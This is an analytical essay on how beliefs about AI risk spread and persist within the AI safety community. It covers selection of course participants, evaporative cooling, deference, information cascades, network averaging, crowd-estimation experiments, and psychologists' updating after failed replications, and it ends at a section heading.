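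Her friends are a tiny sample, but if they are typical, much of the filtering depends on dispositions people had before they heard the first argument, and this makes later arguments look better than they are. Suppose half of the people who start accept any given argument 98% of the time, and the other half accept it 82% of the time. Then 90% accept the first argument. By the tenth, 83% of the remaining audience comes from the receptive half, and over 95% of that audience accepts the argument, although it is no better than the first.

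A rising acceptance rate could also mean that the people who stay are more competent. Those who leave early may have misunderstood something, and in some fields only a few people can follow the hardest work. A small group of believers who are right, but whom outsiders don't understand, would look much the same as a small group misled by selection. The data scientist's case is a small piece of evidence that competence doesn't always make people more likely to stay. She had a master's degree and several years' work in machine learning, and the designer of an AI safety course she had taken guessed that she remained unconvinced largely because her standards of rigour were unusually high.

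People's existing beliefs also influence which other specialities they enter. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 15% accepted or leaned towards theism, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion the figure was over 70%. Few people would rely on these specialists alone to decide whether God exists, even though they know the arguments best. Selection is less of a problem in a subject like botany, where students can enrol without a view on its disputed questions and experiments will correct some of their mistakes. The core of AI safety is closer to the philosophy of religion, because many people joined it after concluding that the risk was large, and decisive evidence may be years away. The comparison fits less well for the many university researchers who now publish on safety topics and may simply have found a technical problem interesting.

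### Introductory courses

Some organisers of university groups have described seeing the filter at work. A former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group wrote, on resigning, about the last week of an introductory course he had taught. He asked five participants what they considered the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI. He encouraged them to apply for conferences and advanced programmes but didn't follow up with the other three, so of the five, a visitor to the advanced programmes would have met only the two who chose AI safety.

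His own conversion had been similar. He had about thirty one-to-one conversations at a conference, then went to a retreat where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew he shouldn't give this much weight, but he went home convinced. If the people at the retreat had mostly learned their views from the same few books and one another, he was counting the same evidence dozens of times. He later found that people rewarded him socially for holding these views and asked him to justify himself only when he gave them up. He also admitted that he probably overestimated teachers' influence, because the students who became most involved tended to start with similar worldviews.

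Another organiser, writing in 2022 and 2023, complained that recruiters have an incentive to use persuasive arguments without checking whether they are sound. For example, a course might report that some share of researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe but leave out how widely experts disagree. Participants might skim the readings, notice that they are confused, and accept the conclusion anyway because the discussion leader does. But the organiser also said that perhaps people can do useful safety work without understanding for themselves why it matters.

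These are the impressions of people who had become worried about such courses. The evidence on how organisers choose participants is firmer. At a workshop for university AI safety groups, about 15 organisers voted on a list of claims. They voted nine to two in favour of accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses, and nine to three against selecting for talent over motivation. They had good practical reasons to value motivation, since unmotivated students drop out, but a student who already thinks the problem is urgent will usually seem more motivated than one who doubts it. Most also thought the same published curricula were a strong basis for a course. If many groups use the same readings, their members will share whatever mistakes the readings contain.

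The critics have proposed several remedies. The easy ones include reading the material during the meeting, asking participants to argue both for and against it, and asking enthusiastic newcomers why they take AI safety seriously. The former Columbia president also wanted groups to run writing programmes in which students work out their own priorities, and to pay organisers much less. A commenter on his post pointed out that groups may not do these things because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. The workshop's organisers, however, voted nine to two for reading during meetings, because many participants don't read thoroughly at home and because they remember more of what they have just read.

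Inviting criticism can improve a course even when the critic stays unconvinced. The Finnish data scientist complained that the course materials described a system as "deceiving" its human evaluators when, in her view, the humans had just labelled images badly. The course designer replaced the passage with a more careful one. If the data scientist had dropped out quietly, later students would probably have read the original.

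### When the moderates leave

A community can become more extreme after recruitment if its less convinced members leave first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, described this in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, because the remaining atoms have less energy on average. Yudkowsky suggested that when a prophecy fails or a scandal breaks, a group similarly loses its doubters, who had restrained the others. The remaining members then hear fewer objections and may become more extreme themselves.

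The first departures can cause others. Suppose nine people put the chance of some disaster at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and anyone 25 points or more below the average feels out of place and leaves. The average starts at 50%, so the people at 10% and 20% leave, which raises it to 60%. The person at 30% then leaves, which raises it to 65%, and so the person at 40% leaves too, despite starting only ten points below the average. The five who remain average 70%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

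Yudkowsky advises tolerating dissenters long after expelling them seems justified, partly because a person with extreme objections makes milder ones seem reasonable. He also argues against taking this too far, pointing to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's belief that a science makes real progress only when its members can take a body of technical knowledge for granted and stop explaining themselves to outsiders. Researchers who constantly had to defend the importance of their subject would get little done.

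The arithmetic of evaporative cooling is sound, but the evidence that it has made real groups more extreme is poor. Yudkowsky relied on a few anecdotes, including one about a mailing list he belonged to and another about a flying-saucer group near Chicago. In 1956 the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter reported that members of the Chicago group became more convinced and began seeking converts after the flood they expected in December 1954 did not come. Yudkowsky noticed that one member had left at once, and he wondered whether such departures explained why the group became more convinced.

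The group described in *When Prophecy Fails* may not have hardened its beliefs after the prophecy failed. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to argue that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date, and that afterwards its leader recanted and the group dissolved. Kelly also cites later studies in which failed prophecies reduced a group's conviction or its efforts to win converts. The belief that such groups usually survive may come from a selection effect, because researchers can find surviving cults more easily than defunct ones.

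The number of people who leave a group also limits how much their departure can explain. When the imprisoned leader of a breakaway Mormon sect was reported to have imposed stricter rules, some people suggested evaporative cooling as the reason, but a commenter pointed out that only 1% of members had left. Losing 1% of a group can raise the average probability its members assign to a belief by about one percentage point at most, so any larger change would have to come from the people who stayed.

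Effective altruism had a crisis in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. A post published the next month, *EA is probably undergoing “Evaporative Cooling” right now*, predicted that the least committed members would leave and that those who remained would be less able to notice mistakes. One reply was that the movement's forum was full of popular criticism. Neither side had figures on who was leaving, and the volume of criticism doesn't show whether the prediction was right, because some of the critics may have been about to leave.

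### The cost of changing one's mind

People who stay in the community may have strong personal reasons not to update. The essay *Changing Minds* (2026) argues that beliefs about contested political and social issues mostly signal membership of a group, so giving one up can mean leaving the group. It is uncertain how far this applies to researchers, who are supposed to disagree with one another and sometimes earn respect for it. But AI safety researchers may owe their jobs, friends and sense of purpose to one belief, and this probably sometimes affects how they weigh evidence against it.

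The Finnish data scientist tried to list what she would lose by reaching each conclusion about AI risk. If she concluded that it was crucial, that would mean her colleagues and former teachers were wrong, and she would probably look for another job, but she could cope with that. If she concluded that it wasn't, she thought she might have to leave a movement she loved. She noticed that in discussions she had begun to voice opinions that helped her fit in, and that new arguments changed those opinions but not what she actually believed. She eventually asked her friends whether they would drop her if she stayed unconvinced. They said they wouldn't, unless she started working actively against AI safety. By then, the fear of having to leave had affected what she said for years.

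Personal incentives can also favour less worry about AI. An employee with shares in an AI company would lose money if she decided that the company should stop building its products. So it is not obvious which way these incentives bias the field as a whole, and they probably differ between a safety non-profit and a company.

When people have a lot to lose by disagreeing, the updating that does happen can also be hard to see. The former Columbia president stopped giving priority to AI safety and stepped away from the community, so a later survey of members would have missed his change of mind. If people who change their minds usually leave, such changes will look rarer than they are.

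### Measuring the effect

Course organisers could find out how much a course persuades people and how much it filters out doubters by following everyone who applies. They would ask applicants for their probabilities before the first meeting, after each stage and for several years afterwards, and pay those who dropped out to keep answering. Individuals' probabilities will rise if the course works mainly by persuasion, whereas if it works mainly by selection they will change little and the average will rise because the doubters have left. Asking each person which step of the argument they reject, and testing whether they understand it, would help to distinguish disbelief from boredom and confusion.

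Courses that turn away half of their applicants could choose among the suitable ones by lottery. Those who lost would be a fair comparison group, and any later difference in belief between the two groups would be due to the course. Organisers could also give some randomly chosen classes a reading list that includes the best criticisms, to see whether the usual list is one-sided enough to change what students believe.

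A lottery among applicants can't correct for the fact that they all chose to apply. To correct for that, researchers would need to pay randomly chosen people to study the whole case, including the steps at which they would normally have stopped. One study has paid sceptics to spend weeks on the arguments, but it chose them because they were sceptical. A random sample of 200 would be large enough to tell whether 35% or 60% of people accept the case. The researchers would have to test the participants' understanding and let critics choose some of the readings, or the result would depend on who wrote the syllabus.

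## Deference, cascades and the spread of beliefs among researchers

People keep influencing one another's beliefs after they join a research community. Nobody can check every claim in a field, so a specialist in neural networks trusts a colleague's judgement on export controls, and the colleague trusts hers on neural networks. Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because that person holds it. It usually makes an individual's beliefs more accurate, but it can leave a community with much less evidence than its members think they have.

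### When deference is reasonable

Deferring makes sense when someone else is better placed to judge a question and you can tell who that is, but less so when you need to learn how to answer such questions yourself. A patient with an unfamiliar illness should usually believe her doctor, but a researcher choosing a problem for the next five years has less reason to believe her mentor. Experts disagree about which problems matter, and she will probably do the work badly if she doesn't understand why it is worth doing. She can also defer partially. If all her colleagues prefer a different project, she might reasonably go along with them when her own preference is slight, but not when it is strong.

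Employees can carry out their organisation's plan while thinking that another would work better, and large projects depend on their doing so. But it is easy to confuse following a manager's plan with sharing her beliefs, because she often does know more than her staff. Members of a team can then come to believe an assumption they made to get on with their work, without anyone having argued for it.

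Deference leads to double counting when people forget it has happened. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes two equally good doctors who examine a patient and reach opposite diagnoses. One always suspends judgement when a colleague disagrees, and the other never does. Suppose the first doctor's examination suggested an 80% chance of some disease and the second doctor's suggested 20%. After they talk, the first says 50% and the second still says 20%. A patient who averages these answers gets 35%, but the two examinations cancel out, so he should be at 50%. He has counted the second doctor's examination twice, because the first doctor's answer already included it.

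Two people who defer to each other can count the same evidence repeatedly. If each mistakes the other's rising confidence for new evidence and becomes more confident in turn, a single experiment can leave both nearly certain. Few people would do this so mechanically, but a weaker version is harder to avoid in a community whose members notice that everyone around them is growing more (or less) worried and don't know why.

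The 2022 post *Dangers of deference* adds that people who expect to defer anyway have less reason to look for new information. If so, deference reduces how much evidence a community collects, as well as distorting how it counts the evidence it has.

### Independent impressions and likelihood ratios

One remedy is for people to keep track of two beliefs. An independent impression is what a person would believe without giving weight to the fact that others believe it, though it can take account of their reasons. An all-things-considered belief also gives weight to their agreement. According to *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the idea seems to have begun with a blog commenter who complained that there was no accepted name for people's opinions before they had factored in everyone else's.

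The usual advice is to report independent impressions in discussion and to act on all-things-considered beliefs. A researcher might estimate some risk at 60% from her own analysis but settle on 25% because most colleagues she respects put it at 10%. If she tells them only the 25%, they can't see how far her analysis differs from theirs, and they may double-count their own opinions when they take hers into account. If she gives both numbers, they can ask what she has seen that they haven't.

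Independent impressions can be hard to recover. *Six Roles for Inclination* gives the example of a student whose answer to a sum is 3 while the answer key says 4. She checks her work three times, still gets 3, and concludes that 4 is probably right. She still knows her own answer because she can redo the sum. But someone who has spent years among people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% may not know what she would have thought among different people. Independent impressions can also have correlated errors, since people who ignore one another's opinions may still have read the same books.

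Even an independent impression combines new evidence with the belief a person started from. *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* shows why this matters with the example of Jane and James, who both think there is a 20% chance that a coin is biased to land heads 75% of the time. Each privately flips the coin five times. Jane gets five heads and raises her estimate that it is biased to 65%. James gets four heads and one tail and raises his to 39%.

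James's flips are about two and a half times as likely from a biased coin as from a fair one, and Jane's are about 7.5 times as likely. The ten flips together are therefore about 19 times as likely from a biased coin, and both of them should be at 83%, not the 52% they get by averaging their conclusions. James's 39% is low only because he started from 20%. His flips are still evidence of bias, so Jane should become more confident when she hears his number, even though it is lower than her own.

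The essay therefore recommends that researchers tell people how strongly their evidence favours a claim, not just what they have concluded. It warns that the likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Most evidence about AI is also less tidy than coin flips, and a researcher may not know what ratio to give to an argument or to a year of working with language models. She can still say what she saw and how surprised she would have been to see it if the claim were false. Describing the evidence itself is better, but takes longer.

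### How a cascade forms

People often see what others do without learning why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that entirely rational people can then stop learning from one another. This happens in an information cascade, where people reasonably follow earlier choices, so their own choices stop revealing their evidence.

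In a simple version of their model, researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new method, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each researcher has a private piece of evidence, perhaps from a small trial, that correctly indicates which method is better two times in three. Each also sees what everyone before her chose, but not their evidence. Anyone who is exactly undecided follows her own evidence.

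The first researcher follows her evidence, so her choice reveals it. If the second researcher's evidence agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out, and he breaks the tie by following his own. Either way, his choice reveals his evidence too.

If the first two researchers both adopted the method, the third knows that both had favourable evidence. Each piece has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the odds that the method is better are 4 to 1. Unfavourable evidence of her own would reduce the odds only to 2 to 1, so she adopts the method even if her own evidence is unfavourable. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds of 4 to 1 and adopts the method too, as does everyone after him. If the first two researchers chose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third relies only on her own, as the first did.

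| Evidence of the first two researchers | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both pieces point the right way | 4/9 | Everyone else chooses correctly |
| They point different ways | 4/9 | The third researcher starts afresh |
| Both pieces point the wrong way | 1/9 | Everyone else chooses wrongly |

At every fresh start, a correct cascade is four times as likely as a wrong one, so one cascade in five is wrong. Even a community of a million would be wrong 20% of the time, because it would be acting on the evidence of two people. If everyone revealed their evidence and the group followed the majority, a group of 11 would be wrong about 12% of the time and a group of 101 less than 0.1% of the time. In the original model, undecided people toss a coin, which makes their choices less informative and raises the share of wrong cascades to two in seven.

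Nobody in the line has made a mistake, because a researcher who follows the others is right 80% of the time, while one who relied on her own evidence would be right only 67% of the time. But a researcher who follows the others doesn't reveal her own evidence, which later people could have used.

Bikhchandani and his co-authors give academic publishing as an example of a cascade. A referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper has some reason to reject it, even if she likes it. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients refused them. In AI safety, the nearest equivalents are choices that everyone can see but few people explain, such as which organisation to join or which research programme to fund.

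### What breaks a cascade

A cascade is easy to break because so little evidence supports it. In the example, one published result as strong as a single researcher's private evidence would reduce the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. The next person whose own evidence was unfavourable would then be undecided and would follow it, even if thousands had already adopted the method. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate what happens over 1,000 decisions when private evidence is right 75% of the time. Without public information, the chance of ending in a correct cascade is 81%. With an average of one public result it is 86%, and with ten it is 98%. (Timing matters, though. They also show that weak public information released before anyone has chosen can make some people worse off, because it can make the early choices less revealing.)

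A well-informed latecomer can also break a cascade, because she has good reason to trust her own evidence over the crowd's. If the best-informed person chooses first, the second person copies her and nobody else's evidence is added to hers. This is a reason to let junior people speak first in a meeting. The economists point out that this order is unlikely to arise by itself, because the people who know most have the least reason to wait.

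Cascades also depend on people making coarse choices, which hide evidence that published probabilities would reveal. If the third researcher announced "67%" instead of just adopting the method, everyone would learn that her evidence was unfavourable, since favourable evidence would have taken her to 89%.

The economists suggest that cascades may explain some episodes in farming. Iowa farmers in the 1930s knew about hybrid corn for an average of nine years before they planted it. In a New Mexico village, the share of growers using hybrid corn rose from nothing to 60% in two years, then fell to 3% after the villagers decided it tasted worse. Both episodes fit the model, but neither is strong evidence for it, because nobody recorded what the farmers privately believed and the farmers could see their neighbours' harvests as well as their choices.

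Laboratory experiments can record people's private evidence. In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported that people deciding in turn, in groups of six, behaved much as cascade theory predicts. Huck and Oechssler (1999) ran another experiment, reported in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than Bayesian reasoning did.

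In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues used longer lines of people. Students at Caltech and UCLA took turns guessing which of two urns was in use, after each had privately seen one ball from it. In theory, nearly every line of 20 or 40 people should have settled into one permanent cascade, but only 25 of the 322 lines did. In the others, somebody eventually broke a run of matching guesses, and 84% of those who did so had seen a ball that favoured the other urn. Their guesses therefore gave useful information to the students after them, and later runs were right more often than earlier ones.

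This is only partly reassuring, because most wrong runs that collapsed formed again around the same mistake. The next run was correct just over 21% of the time. Runs also lasted longer when private evidence was better. In an extra session in which that evidence was right three times in four, 28 of 30 lines kept their first cascade to the end. In another experiment, people offered more money to bet with a run as it got longer, even when the later choices added no information. Over two thirds of them offered prices suggesting that they hadn't recognised the cascade. People who make that error will be slower to abandon a long run than the theory predicts.

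### Averaging through a network

Researchers talk to the same colleagues for years and change their minds gradually. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this, in which each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her colleagues' opinions. If everyone is connected to everyone else, directly or through others, and people keep some weight on their own opinions, the group converges on a single number, which is a weighted average of the opinions people started with. A person's weight in that average is her influence.

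Take three researchers, Ruth, Omar and Lena. Ruth is well known. In each round, she puts 80% of the weight on her own opinion and 10% on each of the others', while Omar and Lena each put half on their own opinion and half on Ruth's. Ruth starts at 10%, Omar at 40% and Lena at 70%.

| | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| After one round | 19% | 25% | 40% |
| After two rounds | 22% | 22% | 30% |
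| Eventually | 23% | 23% | 23% |

Their starting opinions average 40%, but they end up agreeing on 23% because Ruth's influence is five sevenths and the other two have one seventh each. This would be reasonable if Ruth knew much more than the others, but the process gives her the same influence whether or not she does. The three also keep averaging opinions that already contain one another's, without correcting for the repetition.

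In 2010, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson asked under what conditions people who update this naively still reach the truth. They assumed that each person's initial opinion is the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. As the group grows, its final opinion approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

A group can fail that test if one leader gives half the weight to her own opinion and divides the rest among her followers, while each follower gives half to the leader and half to himself. The leader's influence is then one half, whether she has ten followers or a million. If everyone's starting error is equally large, a million people end up about as accurate as four independent people. Because they would all agree, they might look much more reliable than they are.

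A field can meet Golub and Jackson's condition and still be wrong, because correlated errors don't cancel out. The condition also concerns influence rather than fame. If readers check a widely read writer's arguments, she does little damage. An obscure reading list could have great influence if every course uses it.

### Experiments on crowds that see one another's answers

Two well-known experiments tested whether social influence makes crowds less accurate, and they appear to disagree.

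In 2011 Jan Lorenz and three colleagues reported an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered six numerical questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders there in 2006. The students gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers.

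In "How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect", seeing other people's answers made students' estimates more alike but didn't make the group's estimate more accurate. The truth more often fell near the edge of the range of answers or outside it, so the range would have misled an outsider. The students also became more confident without good reason.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more favourable conclusion in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone made three estimates. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and nobody had more connections than anyone else. In others, one central person was connected to everybody, and the rest saw only that person's answer. People in the control groups didn't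 see anyone else's answers.

In the groups without a centre, answers became more alike and the group's estimate became more accurate, because people with worse first answers revised more. Those who were nearly right hardly changed their answers, which gave them more influence, so the group moved towards them. In the groups with a centre, everyone moved towards the central person's answer, so the group's estimate improved only if that was the right direction. One would expect this from DeGroot's model if the weight people give their own answers happens to reflect how accurate they are.

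The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Lorenz and his colleagues mainly found that opinions converged without the group's estimate improving, not that the estimate got worse. Each of their 12 groups answered only two questions under each condition, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement. If a crowd's members move towards its average and the average stays the same, the individuals become more accurate and the average remains as accurate as before. But an outsider can no longer use the spread of answers to judge how uncertain the group should be.

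Whether social influence makes a group more accurate also depends on how the first answers are distributed. If three people guess 10, 100 and 1,000, their average is 370. If each then moves halfway towards that average, their answers become 190, 235 and 685, and the median rises from 100 to 235. The new median is more accurate if the truth is 300 but less accurate if the truth is 100. In 2022 Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect of social influence depends on both the network and the distribution of first answers. For some questions, a more centralised network works better than a decentralised one.

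Becker's result is encouraging for a research community only if its more accurate members are also more stubborn. This is plausible when people estimate the number of sweets in a jar, because someone who has counted carefully knows they have. It is doubtful for AI timelines or the chance of an existential catastrophe, where people may hold firm because they have argued for a position in public, and where they rarely find out who was right.

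### Deference from newcomers to experts

Some members of effective altruism's forums defend their community's habit of deference. One argues that deferring to people who know more does little harm if nobody defers to you in turn. Newcomers copy experts, who form their own views, so influence runs one way and the same evidence can't be counted twice. On this view, experts should be reluctant to move towards one another's opinions, but someone making an important decision should take everyone's opinion into account.

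A simple example supports this defence. If five experts form their views independently and 1,000 newcomers copy them, the newcomers will be about as accurate as the experts, which is probably better than they would have managed alone. The copying doesn't make the experts less accurate. The main loss is that the group never learns what evidence the newcomers had themselves, though newcomers may not have much.

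But the defence depends on people knowing who is copying whom. A survey in which all 1,005 answer would look like overwhelming agreement, and an expert who took it seriously would be treating copies of the experts' own views as further evidence. The experts' independence is also doubtful, because many of them joined the field when they already found the risk convincing. And because AI safety has grown so fast, someone who adopted a view in her first month may be teaching it three years later, and may have forgotten that she never checked it. If the original expert has changed his mind since then, her students could be slow to find out.

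Deference by newcomers is easiest to defend when they say openly that they are deferring. It also helps if they all defer to one public source, such as a particular report, because everyone can then see that many opinions rest on a single piece of work.

### When good reasoning makes a worse group

A research community has to decide what its members should work on as well as what they should believe. When dividing up that work, it can benefit from some members acting on views that most reject. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that if every scientist works on the approach most likely to succeed, too many will work on it and nobody will be left to try the alternatives.

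For example, suppose exactly one of two approaches to a problem is workable, with a 70% chance that it is A and a 30% chance that it is B. A team of *n* people working on the workable approach succeeds with probability *n*/(*n* + 10), so each extra person adds less than the one before. If 100 scientists all choose A, they have a 64% chance of solving the problem. If 60 choose A and 40 choose B, the chance rises to 84%, even though all 100 agree that B probably won't work.

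Kitcher added that selfish motives can bring about nearly the best division. If the scientists care only about winning credit, which each member of the successful team is equally likely to get, they will leave A once it becomes crowded. In this example they stop moving when 74 are on A and 26 on B, and their chance of success is 83%. A scientist who cared only about solving the problem would also move to B if she knew how many people were working on each approach. Kitcher's argument also requires everyone to agree on the odds. AI safety researchers disagree about both the odds and how much adding people helps, and some complain that too many people work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

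Researchers also lose the chance to correct a mistake if they all abandon an approach at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in 2007 with a model from economics. In it, scientists choose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses the treatment she thinks is better, sees the results of the colleagues she is connected to, and updates by Bayes' rule. Once everyone thinks the new treatment is worse, nobody tries it, so no more evidence about it appears. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw everything, but they took longer.

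A simplified calculation shows how sharing results can make a community more likely to abandon a better treatment. An old treatment works half the time, and scientists think a new one is equally likely to work 60% or 40% of the time. It actually works 60% of the time. Ten scientists each try it on ten patients. If they pool their results, there is about a 1.7% chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 patients recover, in which case all ten scientists give up on the better treatment for good. If they don't share, each has about a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do so is around one in 60 million. Those who continue will produce evidence that can later persuade the others to try it again.

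Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor objected in 2017 that sparser communication helps only for some settings of the model. They found that it helped if the community was small, each study was small and the treatments were nearly equally effective. Otherwise, sharing everything was about as reliable and much faster.

The calculation above supports them. Sharing gives the ten scientists a 1.7% chance of permanent error, which they might accept in exchange for speed. But suppose the new treatment could work either 51% or 49% of the time, and it actually works 51% of the time. Ten scientists who share everything then have a 38% chance of giving up on it, while the chance that ten scientists working separately all give up is about one in 34,000. Larger studies would reduce the danger in both cases.

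It isn't clear which case is closer to AI safety. The field's hardest questions resemble the second, since any one study provides little evidence about them, but the field has more than a thousand people and some of its experiments are large. Zollman's model also doesn't imply that researchers should hide their results. He found in 2010 that a group can also avoid settling on an answer too early by including people who start with strong, differing opinions. Combining strong opinions with sparse communication was harmful, because the group took too long to learn anything.

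In 2011, Conor Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and David Danks concluded that a method of inquiry that works well for an individual can work badly for a group whose members all use it, and that one that works badly for an individual can work well for a group. They called this the independence thesis. For example, somebody who never gives up on a favourite theory is a poor scientist by herself, but a community may do very well if it has one such person for every theory and others who follow whoever is getting the best results.

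*Six Roles for Inclination* gives a small example. Five people on a logic team vote on each answer, and the majority decides. Violet is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, with independent errors. Anyone who copies Violet raises their own accuracy from 75% to 90%. But the team is right only 90% of the time if everyone copies her, compared with about 93% if they all vote for their own answers. Copying is better if Violet is right 99% of the time and the others 60%, because voting separately then gives the team only about 82%. It is also better if the others fail on every question that Violet does.

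Members of the logic team can reasonably think that Violet is probably right and still vote for their own answers, because each vote matters only when the other four are split two against two. In the same way, a researcher can defer to her colleagues about which approach is most promising and still work on another. But anyone who ignores good criticism could offer the same justification, and funders may find it hard to tell whether a researcher is keeping a neglected possibility under study or is simply wrong.

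## How large scientific fields respond to contrary evidence

In Zollman's simulations, scientists drop a treatment as soon as the evidence turns against it. Real scientists have reputations and habits, and they don't read everything, so they may respond more slowly. Psychology is a good field in which to check this, because since about 2010 teams of researchers have repeated many of its published experiments. A finding replicates if the repeated experiment gives much the same result. In three large projects, the findings that replicated were about 39% of those from psychology, 61% of 18 from economics, and 62% of 21 from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Psychologists therefore received a lot of contrary evidence within a few years, and several researchers have measured how the field responded.

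### Beliefs after a replication

The most direct way to find out whether scientists update is to ask them for their beliefs before and after they see new evidence. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) surveyed 1,096 psychologists about 27 published findings that groups of laboratories had arranged to test again. The psychologists read summaries of the original studies and estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates. McDiarmid compared these with the estimates that Bayes' rule would give someone who started from the same beliefs and trusted the replications.

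The psychologists changed their beliefs a long way in the right direction, but less than the rule required, both when they should have become more confident and when they should have become less confident. Those with a personal investment in a finding updated about as much as everyone else, and the psychologists did not become more critical of a replication when it contradicted them. These results are better than one would expect if people protect beliefs they have a stake in.

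The shortfall may be partly reasonable. Suppose a psychologist thinks an effect has a 70% chance of being real. A large replication would find no effect 5% of the time if the effect is real and 95% of the time if it isn't. If the replication finds no effect, she should lower her estimate to 11%. But if she thinks there is a 20% chance that the team ran the study so badly that it would find no effect either way, the likelihood ratio is 1/4 instead of 1/19, and she should lower her estimate only to 37%. She could be inventing this doubt to protect her belief, but McDiarmid has some evidence against that. He asked a random subset of the psychologists to predict how they would respond to various results, and they later updated about as much as they had predicted. So they were probably giving replications too little weight before they knew the results.

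Psychologists also seem to be too cautious about mixed results. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) asked researchers how strongly a set of four experiments supported a theory. The researchers' belief in the theory rose with the number of statistically significant results. The corrected abstract concludes that many of them underestimate the evidence for a theory when one or more results are significant. The abstract originally said "overestimate", which van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2025) changed to "underestimate" in *Correction*.

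The corrected version fits the arithmetic better. Suppose each experiment has a 50% chance of a significant result if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Two significant results out of four are then about 28 times as likely if the theory is true, although many readers would consider the evidence evenly balanced. This assumes that nobody left out other experiments or tried several analyses until one gave a significant result. Anyone who read only the abstract in 2023 learned the opposite of what the study had found, and may never have seen the correction.

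### Citations after a failed replication

Researchers' later papers show less sign of updating than their answers to McDiarmid. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations of the original by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. Von Hippel compares new researchers who trust such a literature to explorers setting off to survey the Kong Mountains, a nonexistent range that mapmakers copied from one another for decades.

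*The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* also found little evidence that citations adjusted after 95 replications. A comparison of papers from the psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science* replication projects found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that succeeded, and that the gap did not close after the failures became public. But all three analyses rely wholly or partly on the same 2015 psychology project, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate samples would be.

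*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) examined a larger sample of 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by an average of 14% over 14 years, with the reduction growing over time. This is fairly consistent with von Hippel's result, since he also estimated a fall and could easily have failed to detect one of this size in a sample of 98 articles. Failed replications probably do reduce citations, but slowly and not by much.

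It is unclear how far citations of a paper should fall after it is discredited, because some researchers cite it to criticise it or because they have borrowed its method. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) therefore examined what citing articles said about four prominent findings that large replications had strongly contradicted. After the replications, favourable citations fell a little and unfavourable ones rose a little. Most articles citing the original studies did not mention the replications. Four cases are too few to estimate an average for psychology, but the continuing citations in these cases do not appear to have been mostly criticism.

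### Why beliefs and citations can differ

McDiarmid gave every participant the results, but most authors have to come across them. Suppose 100 authors would normally cite a study, and 30 of them hear that it failed to replicate and change their minds. If half of those 30 leave the study out of their next paper, citations fall by 15%. Someone looking only at citations would conclude that the field had barely reacted, even though everyone who knew about the failed replication had updated.

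The other 15 may keep citing the study out of habit. Researchers reuse the reference lists of their earlier papers, and a reviewer may expect to see the famous study in the introduction. Citing it there does little to commit a researcher to the finding. McDiarmid's participants risked nothing by reporting a new probability in a survey, and they might have been less willing to update if it had meant withdrawing a paper.

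Researchers' choice of topic can also differ from their beliefs. A psychologist may privately give up on an effect but keep studying it because she has a grant to do so, or move to another topic while still believing in the effect. Researchers can also have doubts long before anyone publishes them. Experts who bet on the outcomes of replications in prediction markets predicted fairly well which findings would fail, so some must have doubted findings that their field was still citing.

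The right remedy depends on whether people haven't heard of the contrary evidence or refuse to accept it. A notice attached to the original paper could do a lot of good if people would update on a failed replication but don't know about it. It would do little for those who have read the replication and rejected it. The psychology results suggest that ignorance is a large part of the problem, but no study has tracked the same people's beliefs, citations and choice of topics together.

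### New people instead of changed minds
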